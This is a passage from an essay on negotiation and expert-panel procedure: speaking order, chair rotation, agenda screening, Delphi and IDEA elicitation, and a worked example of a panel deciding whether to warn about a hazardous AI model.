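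When the pressure to conform is very strong, the side that votes first has a large advantage. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert therefore suggest picking the first voter at random, since that person will probably belong to the majority. But a timid first voter may not be candid, and an influential member can still speak up early. A secret ballot avoids these problems, but it is slower and prevents anyone from holding members to account for their votes.

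### Drafts, agendas and small delegations

If the chair changes frequently, no one country can control the text for long, but the negotiation also loses people who have learned what each side will accept. The presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva passes to another member every four weeks. Panke and colleagues found that the Conference's rules were among the most favourable to debate in the 114 organisations they studied, yet it hasn't produced a treaty since the 1990s. Its consensus rule is probably the main reason, though four weeks is also very little time to broker a deal. Keeping two co-chairs for the whole negotiation would preserve more knowledge of what each side will accept, but they would have to agree on every draft.

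Competing drafts make it easier to see what the first drafter left out, but they don't help much against a veto. In July 2022, Ireland and Norway proposed that the UN Security Council renew aid deliveries into Syria for a year, and Russia proposed six months. Russia vetoed the longer renewal, which thirteen members had supported, and only Russia and China voted for the Russian draft. Four days later, the Council settled on six months.

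A public record of amendments would show who asked for a qualifier such as "where appropriate". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar by publishing review comments and its authors' replies once a report is finished. But delegates can still avoid the record by making requests by phone, or by waiting until the chair suspends the session for informal talks, where rules about speaking order or records usually don't apply. The chair could at least report afterwards who attended those talks and what they changed.

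A right to propose agenda items is weaker when others can screen the proposals. Any UN member can propose an item to the General Assembly, but for more than a decade from 1993, the committee that screens the agenda recommended against including an item on Taiwan that Taiwan's allies had requested. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe normally decides by consensus, but ten of its members can together send experts to investigate a serious threat to human rights without the others' consent. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion, 45 states backed Ukraine's request for an investigation, and Russia couldn't block it. This is one of the few cases where the rule clearly changed what happened, although the investigation led to a report, not a binding decision.

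The right threshold depends on the size of the body. Ten states are a quarter of a forty-member group but only about 5% of the UN, where nearly any regional bloc could meet a ten-state threshold and fill the agenda with its own items.

A scientific panel can also choose its subjects collectively, so that no single organiser decides which ones it covers. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again.

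A more basic problem is that small delegations lack people. In trade disputes, developing countries can get subsidised legal advice from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law. An AI equivalent could lend testers to any small delegation that asked. A shared briefing would cost less, but its author would choose the facts, so having two institutes from rival countries write it would be safer. Luongo's work on the IMF suggests that being in the room matters even without many votes, so paying for a second delegate may well help a small state more than a fairer speaking order would.

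### Estimate, talk, estimate again

Researchers have tested structured expert elicitation much more thoroughly than the other remedies. Experts answer a precise question privately, learn what the others think and then answer again.

The oldest common version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts fill in questionnaires anonymously and never meet, so nobody speaks first. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons for them. After two or three rounds, the average or median becomes the group's answer.

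Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed tests of the Delphi method's accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported statistically significant gains. In the others, the gains weren't significant or appeared only for some questions or groups. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with a few ties or mixed results. Many of the tests used students.

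Rowe and Wright also found that what the facilitator sends back matters. In their own experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their answers less than people who saw only averages, but the changes they did make tended to improve their accuracy. People who see only an average can move towards it without learning anything, just as they can with an early speaker's number.

The IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Suppose experts must estimate the chance that a new AI model will help someone disable a power grid within a year.

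1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest one, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.
2. The facilitator converts the ranges to the same confidence level, usually 80%, and shows them to everyone without names.
3. The experts discuss what the question means, what evidence they have and why they differ.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

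The conversion in step 2 stretches or shrinks each range around the best guess:

new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest figure) × 80 / stated confidence.

The upper bound works the same way. If an expert gives a range of 20% to 50% with 60% confidence, and a best guess of 30%, the adjusted range is about 17% to 57%. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends hiding names so that seniority and reputation have less influence on how people judge the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that experts don't have to agree with the group or change their first answer.

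Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, using questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known within months. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups improved, though only slightly. One participant first estimated that divers would find 60 starfish per search, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

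There was no control group, so asking people to think again might have produced some of the improvement. Participants typically changed their best guess on only three of thirteen questions, which suggests that they weren't readily copying each other. Years of experience didn't predict accuracy, so a panel that orders its speakers by seniority may not be ordering them by knowledge. Groups of five to nine were as accurate as all 58 people combined.

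Experts also used IDEA in a US government forecasting tournament. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. *Investigate discuss estimate aggregate structured expert judgement* reports that the method did well against a simple average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

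Hartmann and Rafiee Rad caution that the benefits of methods like IDEA depend heavily on how groups carry them out, since people still have to speak in some order during the discussion. The worry is reasonable, although each expert has seen everyone's first estimate before the discussion starts.

AI researchers have begun using both methods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study with 272 experts. For some questions, it counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers on a five-point scale were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched the median exactly. This is a much stricter test than checking whether anyone objects. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts judged how likely criminals would be to develop and use malware successfully with a hypothetical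 model that could solve a given test task. Because the model is hypothetical, the accuracy of their judgments is hard to check.

### Why this wouldn't settle a treaty

Unlike the number of starfish on the reef, the number of days for which states should require testing can't be measured. Delegates would also have good reason to misstate their positions. If the five states negotiating a testing rule adopted the average of their privately submitted numbers, the state that wants 5 days could submit −12 and get 5, provided the others were honest. Under the same condition, the state that wants 13 could get 13 by submitting 36.

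Using the median, which is 8, would remove this incentive because neither of these states could move it closer to its own ideal by exaggerating. But the state that wants 5 would have to accept 8 without having agreed to it, which the consensus rule exists to prevent. Parliaments and ministries also want to know what their delegates said, so they may not tolerate anonymous answers.

Negotiators could still use the method for factual questions within a treaty, such as how many dangerous models a sixty-day test would miss. They would then bargain over the length of the test using a shared estimate.

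### An urgent warning about an AI model

Suppose a panel of forty experts can issue public warnings, and a testing institute reports that a newly released model can break into hospital networks. The panel might proceed as follows.

Any three members can start the procedure, so a chair can't prevent the question from being reopened. Staff draw nine members by lot, excluding anyone who works for the developer or a competitor. The institute and a second testing team jointly brief the nine, who estimate the chance that the model will cause a serious hospital outage within ninety days, with "serious" defined in advance.

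The panel has also decided beforehand that missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should therefore warn when

9 × chance of an outage > 1 − chance of an outage,

which means whenever the chance is above 10%. To limit the influence of extreme answers, it uses the median.

| | The nine best guesses (%) | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 15, 30, 60 | 6% | 15% |
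| After discussion | 4, 8, 9, 12, 12, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 12% | 17% |

In the discussion, the member who said 60% explains that many hospitals can't install the necessary repair for months. Two others realise they had considered only attacks by skilled criminals. The second median estimate is above 10%, so the panel issues the warning with the range of estimates and the dissenters' reasons.

The first row of the table shows that, with the average, the panel would have voted to warn before anyone had spoken, and only because of one member. Whoever chooses between the average and the median can therefore decide a close case, so the panel must choose before it knows the answers. For the same reason, it must also define "serious" beforehand.

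Nine experts can also all make the same mistake. Rowe and Wright note that in one study where everyone had the same information, Delphi had no basis for improving on separate estimates. If the panel relies on a single institute's flawed test, the median will be flawed too. The second testing team helps only if it can access the model and run its own tests. Estimates of rare events also deserve less trust, because experts get few chances to learn from such events. In one study that Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi made people more accurate about when something would happen, but not about whether it would.

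Delay is the most obvious drawback. Hemming and colleagues needed five weeks, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a process that takes weeks or months. Groups can work much faster. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), groups of five predicted whether other researchers could repeat published findings. They spent about half an hour on each finding and were right 84% of the time, within the range of 61–86% that prediction markets had achieved on other findings. But the organisers had prepared a summary of each finding in advance. Preparing one for a new AI model could take days, and the developer might refuse access.

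A panel that can only warn or stay silent may also wait too long. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee was divided over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and it recommended declaring one only when it met again a week later. Publishing the first median of 6%, with the range, would give hospitals information they could act on sooner, but might cause alarm over a risk the panel hadn't yet discussed.

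Even if the panel keeps the first estimates private, they may leak. A newspaper could report that an expert sees a 60% chance of hospital outages, and the developer could spend the next few hours trying to identify the expert. Members who expected this would probably give more cautious answers the next time. They might also phone each other before writing anything down, which would in effect let the best-connected member speak first.
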